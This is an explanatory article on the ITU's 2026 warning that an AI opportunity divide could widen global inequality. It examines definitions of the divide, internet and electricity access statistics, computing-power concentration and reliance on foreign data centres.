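# The ITU Warning That an AI Opportunity Divide Could Deepen Global Inequality

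## The warning in Doha and the agency behind it

In October 2026 Tomas Lamanauskas, Deputy Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, warned that artificial intelligence could make the world more unequal. He was speaking to the broadcaster Al Jazeera at the ninth World Investment Forum in Doha, Qatar, and Al Jazeera published its report on 25 October, the day the forum opened. According to EconoTimes' *UN Official Warns Unequal AI Access Could Deepen Global Inequality* (2026), the concern was about gaps in access to AI tools and the infrastructure behind them.

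The claim links unequal access to AI, which can be observed today, to a forecast about incomes. For unequal access to widen income gaps between countries, people with access must use AI, that use must bring them better services or higher earnings, and the gains must be proportionally larger in richer countries than in poorer ones. If any of these conditions fails, access could stay very unequal without incomes drifting further apart. The phrase "opportunity divide" refers to the step between access and incomes, a gap in what people can achieve in health, education, work and trade because their access to AI differs.

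The setting helps explain the stress on infrastructure. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) launched the forum in 2008 to bring governments and investors together. Xinhua's *World Investment Forum 2026 opens in Qatar amid global economic uncertainty* (2026) put attendance at more than 5,000, including nearly 50 government ministers, and noted that the forum had a dedicated AI track for the first time. UNCTAD's *AI* (2026), the programme entry for a 45-minute plenary that afternoon subtitled "Building an Inclusive Digital Future", gave the topic as how countries can make digital investment narrow development gaps instead of widening them. Xinhua also reported UNCTAD figures released the same day, which showed that investment in infrastructure, energy, healthcare and food systems had fallen by more than 25 percent in developing countries, and that just 20 economies had received more than 80 percent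 of the world's foreign direct investment in 2025.

### The tools, the infrastructure and the countries

Most of the AI in this debate is generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or computer code in answer to a request. Many newer systems also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the model's outputs resemble the examples in its training data or score well on a test.

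Making that adjustment is called training. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and the developer has to pay for all of it before it has any customers. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a request. Each answer costs very little by comparison, but the total adds up across millions of users. Both training and inference mostly take place in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own heavy-duty power supply and cooling.

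A country can therefore lack the means to train a model and still have the means to run one. ITU Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin (2026), in the speech *29th session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Sustainable Development*, counted 24 countries with computing facilities good enough to train models and 33 with facilities good enough to run them. People in a country with neither can still use AI by sending requests over the internet to a data centre abroad. They need a device, a connection and often a subscription, and they depend on a foreign supplier's prices and terms. As EconoTimes summarised it, the World Bank advises developing countries to use existing tools and adapt them to local needs, since most cannot reasonably pursue leading-edge models of their own in the near term.

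"Poorer countries" also needs defining. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per head: low (Malawi, for example), lower-middle (India), upper-middle (Brazil) and high (Germany). The Bank updates the thresholds every July, and countries move between groups. Because the measure is a national average, two countries in the same group can have very different levels of income inequality.

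UN officials more often use looser labels such as "developing countries" or "the Global South", and the choice of label can change what a figure means. In the April speech, Bogdan-Martin said that the Global South has half the world's internet users but less than ten percent of global data centre capacity. Three months later, ITU's standards director, Seizo Onoe, gave the same two figures in *AI for Good 2026* (2026) for developing countries other than China. The exclusion matters because China has a large data centre industry.

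### What the ITU can and cannot do

Governments created the union in 1865 to manage the first international telegraph networks, which makes it the oldest agency in the UN family. Its remit has since grown to include the telephone, radio, satellites and, most recently, AI. The Geneva-based ITU now has 194 member states, along with more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Member states meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which elects the leadership and sets the strategy and finances. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs the agency.

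The union's strongest powers concern radio. Transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other, as can satellites, so governments use ITU to agree on who may use which frequencies and orbital positions. The resulting rules are treaty law. Fiona Alexander, in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026), describes how a 12-member Radio Regulations Board interprets them and settles disputes, with billions of dollars of commercial and military equipment at stake.

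Standards, the technical specifications that let equipment and software from different makers work together, are less binding. Companies generally adopt them because incompatible products are expensive. Lamanauskas (2025) reports in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* that by March 2025 ITU had published 120 standards on AI and had 130 more in development. Part of Lamanauskas's case for common standards is that they lower costs and make technology more affordable for poorer countries. The subjects have since changed with the technology, and in July 2026 Onoe announced a new group to work on identity and trust for AI agents.

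ITU also runs development projects, trains officials, advises governments on policy, compiles statistics on who is online and convenes meetings. ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, coordinated the secretariat for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to Bogdan-Martin's remarks to the opening session (*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

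ITU has no power to redistribute AI. It cannot tax anyone, and it cannot order a company to build a data centre in Malawi or to cut the price of a chatbot there. It also cannot pay for such things itself. ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) comes to 327.2 million Swiss francs for the two years, including 57.6 million for the development sector. Member states supply a little over two thirds of the money, and each government chooses its own contribution, in units of 318,000 francs a year. Planned spending at first exceeded expected revenue by about 6 million francs, and ITU's *Annual review of revenue and expenses of the implementation of the budget* (2026) describes the tighter spending controls that followed. ITU estimates in its 2026 activity report that connecting everyone meaningfully by 2030 would cost 2.6 to 2.8 trillion US dollars, tens of thousands of times the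 development sector's two-year budget.

Member states have also fought over how far the agency's remit should reach. Alexander, who as a US official managed the government's withdrawal from oversight of the internet's address system, recounts that Russia and China favoured top-down government control of the internet, while the United States and its allies wanted to keep a looser arrangement that includes companies and civil society. Alexander thinks this dispute is fading, but it is still a reason to doubt that governments would readily give ITU binding authority over AI. ITU officials rely largely on persuasion, and an interview at an investment forum is a normal way for a deputy secretary-general to do that.

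### Lamanauskas and the argument

Lamanauskas is Lithuanian and, according to UNCTAD, has worked in telecoms and digital policy for 25 years, for regulators, companies and international organisations. Member states elected him in 2022 with 105 votes, against 59 for the runner-up, Chaesub Lee of South Korea. He took office in January 2023. He oversees the agency's finances and operations and promotes the Digital Infrastructure Investment Initiative, in which ITU and seven development finance institutions look for ways to pay for networks in places that private investors avoid.

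Lamanauskas had already made a version of the Doha warning at ITU's AI for Good summit in 2023. *2.7 billion people are still not even online*, Bustos Iliescu's write-up, takes its title from his words. He was then mainly concerned with people without the internet, who could neither benefit from AI nor protect themselves from its risks. His February 2024 speech to the UN's Economic and Social Council, published as *Let's not let AI leave the world behind*, added a second concern. A handful of countries held nearly half of all AI publications and patents, and he asked whether equitable access was possible under those conditions.

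By March 2025 the second worry had become the main one. Lamanauskas wrote of "extreme imbalances between countries and regions" in who holds patents, who releases new tools, where computers process and store data, and who can use AI at all. He added that gaps in infrastructure, skills and policy "risk leaving an enormous part of the world even further behind." At UNCTAD's conference later that year, he gave the example that Africa holds less than 1 percent of the world's data capacity, as UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue* records.

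Lamanauskas mainly proposes investment as the remedy. In *Wiring for progress*, a June 2025 article for the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*, he wrote about connecting everyone and said that "public funding alone cannot do it." He argued that governments should use regulation and policy to attract private money. The forum was an obvious place to repeat this argument because many investors attended.

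His speeches are also more hopeful about AI than a one-line summary of the warning suggests. The 2024 article cites Tolbi, a Senegalese start-up that uses satellite data to advise smallholders, and reports that some cashew farmers who followed its guidance more than tripled their yields. It also repeats a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add up to 4.4 trillion dollars in value to the world economy. The first is an anecdote and the second a projection, so neither is strong evidence, but the warning holds only if something like them is true, because poor countries would lose little by missing out on AI if it did little for farmers, patients or firms.

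Lamanauskas will soon leave the post. On 13 November 2026, at the Plenipotentiary Conference, also in Doha, member states elected Adel Darwish of Bahrain as the next Deputy Secretary-General. Darwish won 90 of the 177 votes, according to TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026). Carlos Baigorri of Brazil was eliminated before the final round, with 51 votes to Darwish's 54. Darwish has run ITU's regional office for the Arab States since 2020. The new term runs from 2027 to 2030.

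The new deputy is unlikely to change the agency's message, because Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin holds the same view and is staying. Member states re-elected her the day before they chose Darwish. In April she called the prospect of AI deepening inequality a "Second Great Divergence", after the historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. She traced it to gaps in infrastructure, investment and capacity. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) reports her saying at the opening of the November conference that countries enter the next phase of digital change from vastly different starting points.

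### How much weight the statement carries

Lamanauskas gave an informed official's judgement in Doha. His claim, as EconoTimes reported it, did not include how much inequality might rise, when, or by what mechanism. A claim that inequality could rise is hard to refute and, on its own, gives a finance minister little to plan with.

The warning's source also matters. ITU's two strategic goals for 2024 to 2027 are universal connectivity and sustainable digital transformation. Its corporate members, which include companies that would build and sell the networks it calls for, pay it about 28 million francs over the current budget period. Lamanauskas himself promotes an initiative to raise money for digital infrastructure. An agency with these goals and ties will tend to see a shortage of infrastructure as the main obstacle, where an education ministry might see a shortage of teachers and an economist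 might point to weak firms or bad roads. ITU may still be right, but its word should not settle whether a lack of cables and data centres is what holds poorer countries back.

ITU does, however, know more about connectivity than anyone else. It collects the world's main statistics on the subject, and other UN bodies, development banks and academic researchers build on them. Those statistics do not always support the agency's case. In 2023, ITU officials said that 2.7 billion people were offline, and they now say 2.2 billion. The two figures come from separate annual estimates, and part of the drop may be revision, but an agency that wanted only to alarm people would have little reason to publicise the lower one.

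ITU has less authority on the effects of AI than on access to it. Counts of internet users and data centres show who could use AI, but not whether a clinic in Kenya treats patients better once it has an AI tool, or whether average incomes in Kenya and Germany will be further apart in 2040 than they are today. Evidence on those points has to come from surveys of AI use, field experiments and economists' models, and ITU produces little of it.

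## What digital divide, AI divide and opportunity divide mean

Officials often use the same words for access to AI and for what people gain from it. Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit*, left open whether AI would become a bridge to opportunity or "another fault line dividing those with access from those without." But someone can have access to AI and gain very little from it, so separate terms make the warning easier to assess.

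The digital divide is the gap between people or countries in access to the internet and digital devices, in how they use them, and in what they gain from them. A village without a mobile signal is at a disadvantage in access. The AI divide is the gap between countries in the means to build, run and use AI systems. A country with excellent broadband may still lack those means if it has few engineers and no suitable data centre. The opportunity divide is the gap in what people can achieve because their access to AI differs. For example, software might read one patient's scan within minutes, while another patient with the same illness waits weeks for a radiologist because their hospital could not get the software.

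Some parts of the AI divide are much harder to close than others. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), adopting existing AI tools takes the least money, skill and infrastructure, adapting them takes more, and "advancing" AI by building leading models takes the most.

Usage of these terms varies, so figures on a "divide" may not all compare the same things. *Mapping the AI Divide in Undergraduate Education* (2025) uses "AI divide" for differences between individuals and groups, while ITU's *Bridging the Intelligence Divide* (2026), the programme entry for a conference session, uses "intelligence divide" for the gaps between countries.

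### Access, use and outcomes

The phrase "digital divide" originated in the United States in the mid-1990s, when researchers mostly asked who had a computer and an internet connection. In *Digital Divide*, the communication scientist van Dijk (2017) argues that the metaphor is misleading because it suggests two groups separated by a fixed gap, when the inequalities are matters of degree and change over time.

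In *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Hargittai (2001) explained why gaps in access tend to shrink. A new technology first reaches people who have every advantage, such as well-paid urban graduates with office jobs. Few people have them all, but many have one or two, so the technology soon spreads to them, and they teach their relatives and friends. This argument assumes that the advantages are only loosely correlated, which is a safer assumption within the United States than across the world, since low incomes, unreliable electricity and weak schools tend to occur in the same places.

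Once nearly everyone is online, access can no longer explain much inequality. DiMaggio and Hargittai expected five differences among users to matter more: the quality of their equipment, their freedom to use it when and how they like, their skill, the help they get from other people, and their purpose in using it. They hypothesized that these differences would affect people's education, earnings and political influence, and left the hypotheses for others to test.

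Later researchers sorted such differences into three levels. The first-level divide is a gap in access, the second-level divide is a gap in skills and use, and the third-level divide is a gap in outcomes, such as finding a job or getting better healthcare. Hargittai coined "second-level divide" in 2002, and van Deursen and Helsper added the third level in *The third-level digital divide* (2015). They found that people of higher social status got more out of the internet in several areas of life, and that the difference was in what they achieved online rather than how extensively they used it. In 2017, a systematic review by Scheerder, van Deursen and van Dijk, *Determinants of Internet skills, uses and outcomes*, concluded that researchers had neglected the third level.

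Van Dijk's theory connects the levels in a loop. Unequal resources lead to unequal access, which leads to unequal participation in society, which reinforces the inequality of resources. If AI works the same way, a temporary lag in access could have lasting effects.

Researchers have begun to apply the levels to AI. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that in Italy, gender, age, education and income influenced who used chatbots but had no consistent influence on what people did with them. Productive use was associated with training and skill, and half of users had received no training. An adoption rate would not show these differences in use because it counts only whether people used AI.

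The opportunity divide belongs at the third level, and the idea is older than generative AI. In *Virtual Inequality* (2003), a study of low-income communities in the United States, Mossberger, Tolbert and Stansbury described an "economic opportunity divide" alongside divides in access, skill and democratic participation. Van Dijk's *The Digital Divide* counts it among the outcomes.

Most of this research compares individuals within one country, so its findings may not fully apply to whole countries. DiMaggio and Hargittai admitted that they had paid little attention to differences between countries, and thought that citizenship might predict internet use as well as income or education did. A country's gain can also differ from the sum of its users' gains. If a Kenyan firm pays a foreign company for AI, the firm may become more productive while part of the benefit leaves Kenya as subscription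 fees.

### What "opportunity" adds to "access"

The economist Amartya Sen drew a useful distinction between the goods people have and what they can do with them. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University, asked what people who care about equality should want to equalise. The philosopher John Rawls had proposed "primary goods", all-purpose means such as money and basic liberties. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who cannot walk needs more money than others to get around, so equal incomes leave that person less mobile. Sen proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do and be. Bernard Williams, discussing Sen's later work in *Freer than others* in the London Review of Books, summarised the objection by saying that primary goods are means rather than ends.

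A chatbot account is a means in this sense, and the capability is being able to get a child's fever treated. To use the account to get that treatment, a parent also needs a charged phone, enough literacy to describe the symptoms, and a clinic that stocks the medicine. The World Bank calls such things "complements" and lists reliable infrastructure, good education, strong institutions and data in local languages. It adds that developing countries often lack all of them, which would delay AI's effect on growth.

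Writers who use the word "opportunity" do not necessarily mean capabilities. Van Dijk (2006) applied Sen's question to the digital divide literature and found ten possible answers, including life chances, freedom, skills and capabilities. The most popular was "technological opportunities", which in practice meant physical access to computers and networks. *AI's Dividing Line*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), is closer to Sen. It describes AI as able to reshape people's "opportunities and choices, freedoms and agency."

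Sen's idea also differs slightly from the third level, because a capability is something a person could do, while a survey of outcomes records what the person did. A nurse who could use an AI tool but prefers a colleague's advice has lost no opportunity, yet would appear in the data as having gained nothing from AI. Outcomes are still a reasonable stand-in for opportunity when comparing countries, because individual preferences are unlikely to explain a large and lasting gap between them.

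### Four hard cases

A farmer with a failing maize crop can ask a chatbot that runs in a data centre abroad for advice, even if the farmer's country has no means to build or run AI. According to the World Bank, simple AI tools can work by text message or voice call on a basic phone. But access may not give the farmer an opportunity. Advice based on another continent's soils may be wrong, and correct advice about fertiliser does not help a farmer who cannot afford any.

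A country whose data centres serve only foreign customers would do well in a count of computing capacity and collect some taxes and rent, but its schools and hospitals would have no more AI than before. Local people could end up worse off if the data centres strained a weak electricity grid. This is a reason to ask who may use data centres as well as where they are.

A student with a free account whose language the model handles badly would probably count as an internet user and an AI user in official statistics, so the problem appears only at the second level. *Beyond Automation* (2025), a conceptual work, contrasts nominal access with the sustained access that lets people build skills and routines, and lists usage quotas and unstable platforms as obstacles. Language is another obstacle. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, found that people turned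 to English disproportionately often where models served the main local languages poorly. A student who reads English well can therefore get much more from the same account than a classmate who does not. The developer could also have made a better product, so this difference should not be put down to the classmate's lack of skill.

The last case is a worker who earns very little labelling images or rating answers so that a company abroad can train a model. This worker has a device, a connection and some skill, so the usual measures of the digital divide show no problem. The worker also takes part in building AI, and the job may be an opportunity of a kind if it is better than the alternatives. But most of the value of the work may go to the company, and none of the three terms describes that uneven split.

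### Inclusion on bad terms

Richard Heeks, who studies digital technology and development, calls such situations adverse digital incorporation. People take part in a digital system, but it lets a more advantaged group capture a disproportionate share of the value of their work or resources. In one of his examples, small hotels and travel agencies in Africa join global booking platforms to reach tourists directly, but the platforms benefit most.

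Some people join such systems because they do not know the terms or underestimate the risks, and some because they have no choice, as when a government requires digital registration for public services. Others have no better option, so exclusion from good jobs can push people into joining on bad terms. Heeks attributes the unequal split to power. The stronger side designs the system, has more money and expertise, often benefits from the rules, and can replace one worker far more easily than the worker can replace the platform. The less advantaged group may still gain something, since the concept concerns how the parties divide the value.

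The ITU warning is mainly about people whom AI leaves behind. If Heeks is right, inequality could also grow because poorer countries are brought into the AI economy as suppliers of cheap labour and data and as customers of a few foreign companies. Giving everyone an internet connection and a chatbot account would close the gap in access without changing these roles. Inequality would also depend on pay, prices, competition and control over data.

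But an unfair split does not always widen income inequality between countries. Suppose two countries have equal populations and average incomes of 1,000 and 50,000 dollars, and AI work adds 10 dollars per person in the poorer country and 90 in the richer one. Average income grows by 1 percent in the poorer country and 0.18 percent in the richer one, so the ratio between them falls from 50 to about 49.6, even though the gap in dollars grows by 80. The labeller may have a justified complaint about pay even while relative inequality is falling.

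### The warning as an argument

Written out as an argument, the warning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Access to AI is unequal between countries.
2. The use of AI is therefore unequal.
3. Using AI brings real gains.
4. Those left out do not catch up by other routes.

Therefore, inequality between countries grows.

Refuting one of its premises would defeat this argument, but it would not show that inequality will stay the same. Even if access were equal, inequality could grow through, for instance, adverse incorporation, in which people are included on terms that disadvantage them.

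Premise 1 would be false if people in low-income countries could get affordable AI of similar quality about as easily as people in rich countries. They can't today, but that could change. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This is encouraging, though middle-income countries are not the poorest. Researchers disagree about whether such gaps close. Some expect "normalisation", in which nearly everyone eventually gets access, and others "stratification", in which some groups always have the newer and more expensive technology first.

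The second premise is a causal claim that could be wrong in two ways. People in poorer countries might use AI as much as people elsewhere despite worse access, perhaps by sharing phones. Or use might stay unequal even where access is equal, which would be better explained by language, skills or the kinds of jobs people do, and more infrastructure would not help much. What people use AI for also matters. In Daepp and Slaughter's 2024 data, schoolwork made up a larger share of use in poorer countries and leisure a larger share in richer ones, which could favour the poorer countries if schoolwork does more for later earnings. However, early users may not be typical, as DiMaggio and Hargittai cautioned in 2001 about a similar pattern among disadvantaged internet users.

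Careful trials that found no improvement in learning, health or earnings among AI users would count heavily against premise 3. The size of the gains also matters, because large enough gains in a poor country could narrow the relative earnings gap even if fewer people there use AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of workers in a rich country use AI and earn 2 percent more as a result, while 15 percent of workers in a poor country use it and earn 10 percent more. If users start out with average earnings, average earnings rise by 1.2 percent in the rich country and 1.5 percent in the poor one. This could happen if AI is most valuable where doctors, teachers and agricultural experts are scarce.

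Premise 4 is the hardest to test, because it concerns the long run. It would be false if poorer countries kept growing faster than rich ones through manufacturing, migration or better farming, whatever happened with AI. It would also be false if they adopted AI late but cheaply, or benefited from other people's use of it, as when a farmer hears an AI-generated weather forecast on the radio. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but only if governments act quickly to close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

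## Unequal access: internet, electricity and computing power

The warning's first premise is that access to AI is unequal between countries. Using AI requires an internet connection, a charged device, enough money, and a data centre somewhere in the world to run the model. Poorer countries are behind on all of these, but to different degrees, and some of the gaps matter less for AI than they appear to.

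Facts and Figures 2026, which ITU (2026) released on 3 November, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, are online and 2 billion are offline. In high-income countries 93 percent of people use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. The gap is wider for 5G mobile networks, which reach 86 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones.

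### How much of the improvement is real

A year earlier, ITU had estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline and that 23 percent of people in low-income countries used the internet. A rise to 32 percent in one year would be extraordinary, and most of that increase probably did not happen.

ITU revises its past estimates as better data arrive. Its 2026 release raised the 2025 estimate of people online from 6 billion to 6.1 billion and cut the estimate of people offline from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion. So roughly half of the apparent fall of 200 million in the offline population comes from growth in internet use and half from this correction, though the figures are too rounded for an exact split. A year earlier, ITU had made a much larger correction, raising its 2024 estimate of people online from 5.5 billion to 5.8 billion, a change bigger than the growth it now estimates from 2025 to 2026.

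The release gives no revised 2025 figure for low-income countries, so the nine-point rise has to be checked another way. A change in which countries belong to the group does not appear to explain it. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?*, only Togo moved up out of the low-income group in July 2026, mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7 percent and so raised its income per head. Losing Togo would, if anything, have lowered the group's average. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026), the latest edition of an index that scores countries' connectivity from 0 to 100, gives Togo 39 for "universal connectivity", which combines internet use, household connections and mobile broadband subscriptions, compared with an average of 30 for low-income countries.

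Ethiopia is a bigger complication because it has far more people. The World Bank left it temporarily unclassified in 2025–26, as Trinity College Dublin's *World Bank Group Classified Low and Lower-Middle Income Countries FY 26* notes, so ITU may have left it out of one year's average and included it in the next. But Ethiopia's score on the same measure is about 27, which is below average, so adding it is very unlikely to have raised the average by several points.

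The remaining explanations are growth and better data. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) reported that internet use was growing by 7.4 percent a year in the least developed countries, a UN category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group. Growth at that pace would have raised 23 percent to just under 25 percent. The other seven points are therefore most likely corrections to the data, which now include people who were already online but had not been counted.

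Other comparisons between the two editions support this reading. The share of urban residents online fell by three percentage points while the rural share rose by five, and tens of millions of city dwellers are unlikely to have stopped using the internet in a year.

| Estimate | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| People online | 6.0 billion (since revised to 6.1) | 6.3 billion |
| People offline | 2.2 billion (since revised to 2.1) | 2.0 billion |
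| Internet use, high-income countries | 94% | 93% |
| Internet use, low-income countries | 23% | 32% |
| Internet use, urban areas worldwide | 85% | 82% |
| Internet use, rural areas worldwide | 58% | 63% |
| 5G coverage, high-income countries | 84% | 86% |
| 5G coverage, low-income countries | 4% | 4% |
| Mobile phone ownership, low-income countries | 53% | 57% |

The corrections are large because the underlying data are sparse. ITU (2025) explains in its methodology that few countries run household surveys on internet use, mainly because of the cost, and that results can take two years or more to appear. ITU fills the gaps with a model based on more easily observed data, such as mobile subscriptions, prices and national income. It then projects the current year from each country's past growth and from the growth of countries with similar levels of use. Group averages are weighted by population,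 so one new survey in a large country can change the figure for the whole group. Data availability is also declining. ITU's index covered 164 economies in 2025 and 159 in 2026, and ITU had to estimate or impute a fifth of the values in the latest edition.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether internet use in low-income countries rose by two percentage points or nine. At two points a year, these countries would need about 30 years to reach today's level in high-income countries. They would need about 15 years if internet use kept growing by 7.4 percent a year, and seven years at nine points a year. The warning's premise depends less on the growth rate, because even on the higher estimate more than two thirds of people in low-income countries are offline today.

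### People with a signal who stay offline

Analysts distinguish between the coverage gap, which is people whom no network reaches, and the usage gap, which is people who have a network available but do not use it. Policies to build new masts help only people in the coverage gap.

Most people who are offline are in the usage gap, meaning they live within range of a mobile broadband network (3G or better) but do not use the internet. In 2025, 2.2 billion people were offline. About 312 million people lived out of range, according to ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025), which left around 1.9 billion in the usage gap. Coverage has since risen to 97 percent of the world's population, but almost a quarter of humanity is still offline (Bika, 2026, *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*).

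The coverage gap is larger in the poorest countries, but even there the usage gap exceeds it. In the least developed countries, 12 percent of people had no mobile broadband signal in 2025 and 34 percent were online, so 54 percent were within reach of a network but not using it. The last figure may be too high, given how far ITU has since revised its estimates for poor countries. Coverage figures can also make service look better than it is. They come largely from operators and regulators and record where service is available, so a household may still count as covered if its signal is weak or the mast serving it often loses power.

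Price is one reason people with a signal stay offline. ITU tracks the price of the cheapest mobile data plan in each country that includes at least five gigabytes a month. In the least developed countries, the median price in 2026 was 6.1 percent of average income, about three times the UN-backed Broadband Commission's 2 percent target. The world median was 1.2 percent. Prices are falling, and in 2026 landlocked developing countries and small island states each met the target as a group for the first time. Fixed broadband is far too expensive for most people in low-income countries, where in 2025 it cost more than a quarter of average income and there was less than one subscription for every 100 people.

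Many people also lack a device. In low-income countries, 57 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and some of these phones can only make calls and send texts. But a lack of phones does not fully explain why people are offline. In Africa in 2025, 66 percent of people owned a phone and 36 percent were online, so many phone owners were not using the internet.

Skills are harder to measure. ITU counts people as having basic digital skills if they have recently done at least one activity in each of five areas, such as online communication and safety. Only eight countries have reported enough data to calculate this, and the share of their internet users with basic skills ranged from 16 to 74 percent. Age differences in internet use provide some indirect evidence. In low-income countries, people aged 15 to 24 were 1.9 times as likely to be online as everyone else. Young people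 mostly live in the same places as their parents, with the same networks and prices, and rarely have more money, so differences in schooling, confidence and interest probably account for much of the gap.

Electricity affects both gaps, because masts and phones both need it. *Tracking SDG7* (2025), a joint report by the International Energy Agency, the World Bank and three other agencies, counted 666 million people without electricity in 2023, about 85 percent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Many households without power charge their phones at a shop or from a small solar panel, but this takes time and money. People who have to ration a battery are less likely to use it for long chatbot conversations. Clinics and schools have more trouble, because a laptop that works only three hours a day is of little use for keeping records or teaching.

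The usage gap complicates ITU's case for infrastructure. If most offline people already live within reach of a network, cheaper data and phones, reliable power and training may bring more of them to AI than new masts would. ITU makes a similar point. In its index, low-income countries score 24 points lower on universal connectivity than on "meaningful connectivity", a score that mostly depends on infrastructure. In high-income countries the gap is 4 points. ITU explains that networks depend on operators' investment, while internet use depends more on people's behaviour and changes more slowly.

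### Does AI need a fast connection?

Bika reads the 5G figures as a sign that people in poorer economies could fall further behind as AI services demand faster connections. This is plausible for some uses, but text needs very little data. A 500-word answer is about three kilobytes, or roughly 100 kilobytes if formatting and other overhead add 30 times as much. A heavy user who asked a text chatbot 1,000 questions a month would then use about 0.1 gigabytes, around 3 percent of the 3.4 gigabytes that the average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries carries each month.

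A 3G connection can therefore support the most common kind of chatbot, and the 5G coverage figure of 4 percent overstates the disadvantage for people who mainly want to ask questions. An AI model runs in the data centre, so a more capable model does not automatically need a better connection. The connection needed depends on how much data passes between the user and the model.

A clinic that uploads medical scans or a student who learns through video lessons needs much more capacity. In low-income countries, 4G reached only 56 percent of people in 2025, and 38 percent in rural areas. Mobile speeds there are about 30 percent of those in high-income economies, and fixed speeds about 20 percent, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025). Connection speed will matter more if the most useful AI products come to rely on live video.

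### Where the computing power is

Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, is distributed even more unequally than internet access. ITU officials say the Global South has less than 10 percent of the world's data centre capacity, and Africa less than 1 percent. These figures are only a rough guide to AI compute, because capacity usually means the electrical power that data centres can supply to their equipment, and much of that equipment stores files or runs websites. A country can have a fair amount of data centre capacity but hardly any of the specialised chips that AI needs.

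Counts of those chips are less complete but more relevant. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and elsewhere, compiled data on 500 large AI computing systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance in the dataset, China had about 15 percent, and the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, had roughly 10 percent. The exact shares are uncertain because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total and some owners conceal their systems. The shares may also have changed since then, as companies have been building very quickly, but no plausible correction would give low-income countries a substantial share.

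Control over AI computing power depends only partly on where the data centres are. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines their location, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. If an American cloud company built a data centre in another country's capital, that country's government would gain some legal authority over the building. The company would still decide what to run there and on what terms, and would probably use chips from Nvidia, another American company. Counting the countries that host AI data centres therefore overstates how widely control over compute is spread.

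### Using AI from data centres abroad

A serious objection to using these figures as a measure of access is that people can use AI without having a data centre nearby. Most people in rich countries who use AI do not know where the computers running it are. If a teacher in Malawi can reach the same model as a teacher in Germany, a shortage of data centres in Malawi may not matter to either of them. The strength of this objection depends on what people want to do with AI.

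For everyday use, people can mostly rely on data centres abroad. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes about a tenth of a second. A model usually takes several seconds to write a reply, so the user would hardly notice if the data centre were next door. A student, farmer or shopkeeper gains far more from cheaper mobile data than from a national data centre. However, using distant data centres makes a country dependent on international cables, and damage to one can slow or interrupt every foreign service at once.

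A health ministry may be unwilling or legally unable to send patient records to a model hosted abroad. It may still not need a large data centre, because some developers publish open-weight models that anyone can download, and a modest one can run on a few servers in the ministry's own building. The ministry would have to pay for the servers and find staff to maintain and secure them, and the model would probably be weaker than the best ones available online. For most governments, this is a case for a small amount of secure domestic computing, shared between ministries, rather than for a national AI industry.

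**Training local models.** A university that wants a better model for a local language can adjust an open-weight model, which takes far less compute than training one from nothing. It can also rent chips abroad and download the result, so the chips don't need to be nearby. But researchers without a budget still can't afford to rent them. At an assumed price of three dollars an hour per chip, eight chips would cost about 4,000 dollars for a week. A well-funded laboratory could easily pay this, but it is more than three years of average income in any low-income country, and research usually takes many failed attempts. A subsidised allowance of foreign compute might help these researchers as much as a local facility, if they could count on it for years at a time.

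**Prices in foreign currency.** Buyers often pay for foreign AI services in dollars or at prices that follow the dollar. If a country's currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, a service whose dollar price stays the same becomes 25 percent more expensive in local currency. A school or small firm that earns only local currency cannot easily protect itself against this. Domestic data centres would only partly solve the problem. Their owners would pay staff, and possibly electricity suppliers, in local currency and spread part of the cost over several years, but they import the chips and often borrow in dollars to buy them.

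The objection is weakest on loss of service. A foreign company can leave a market, raise its prices or block a customer, and its government can force it to. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara had gone to court. Microsoft's data centres in India did not prevent the interruption, which supports Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's point that ownership matters as well as location. The more a country's hospitals, tax offices and banks come to depend on AI, the more harm such an interruption would do. Having several suppliers, along with an open-weight model that local staff know how to run, would give some protection and cost much less than building a complete domestic supply of compute.

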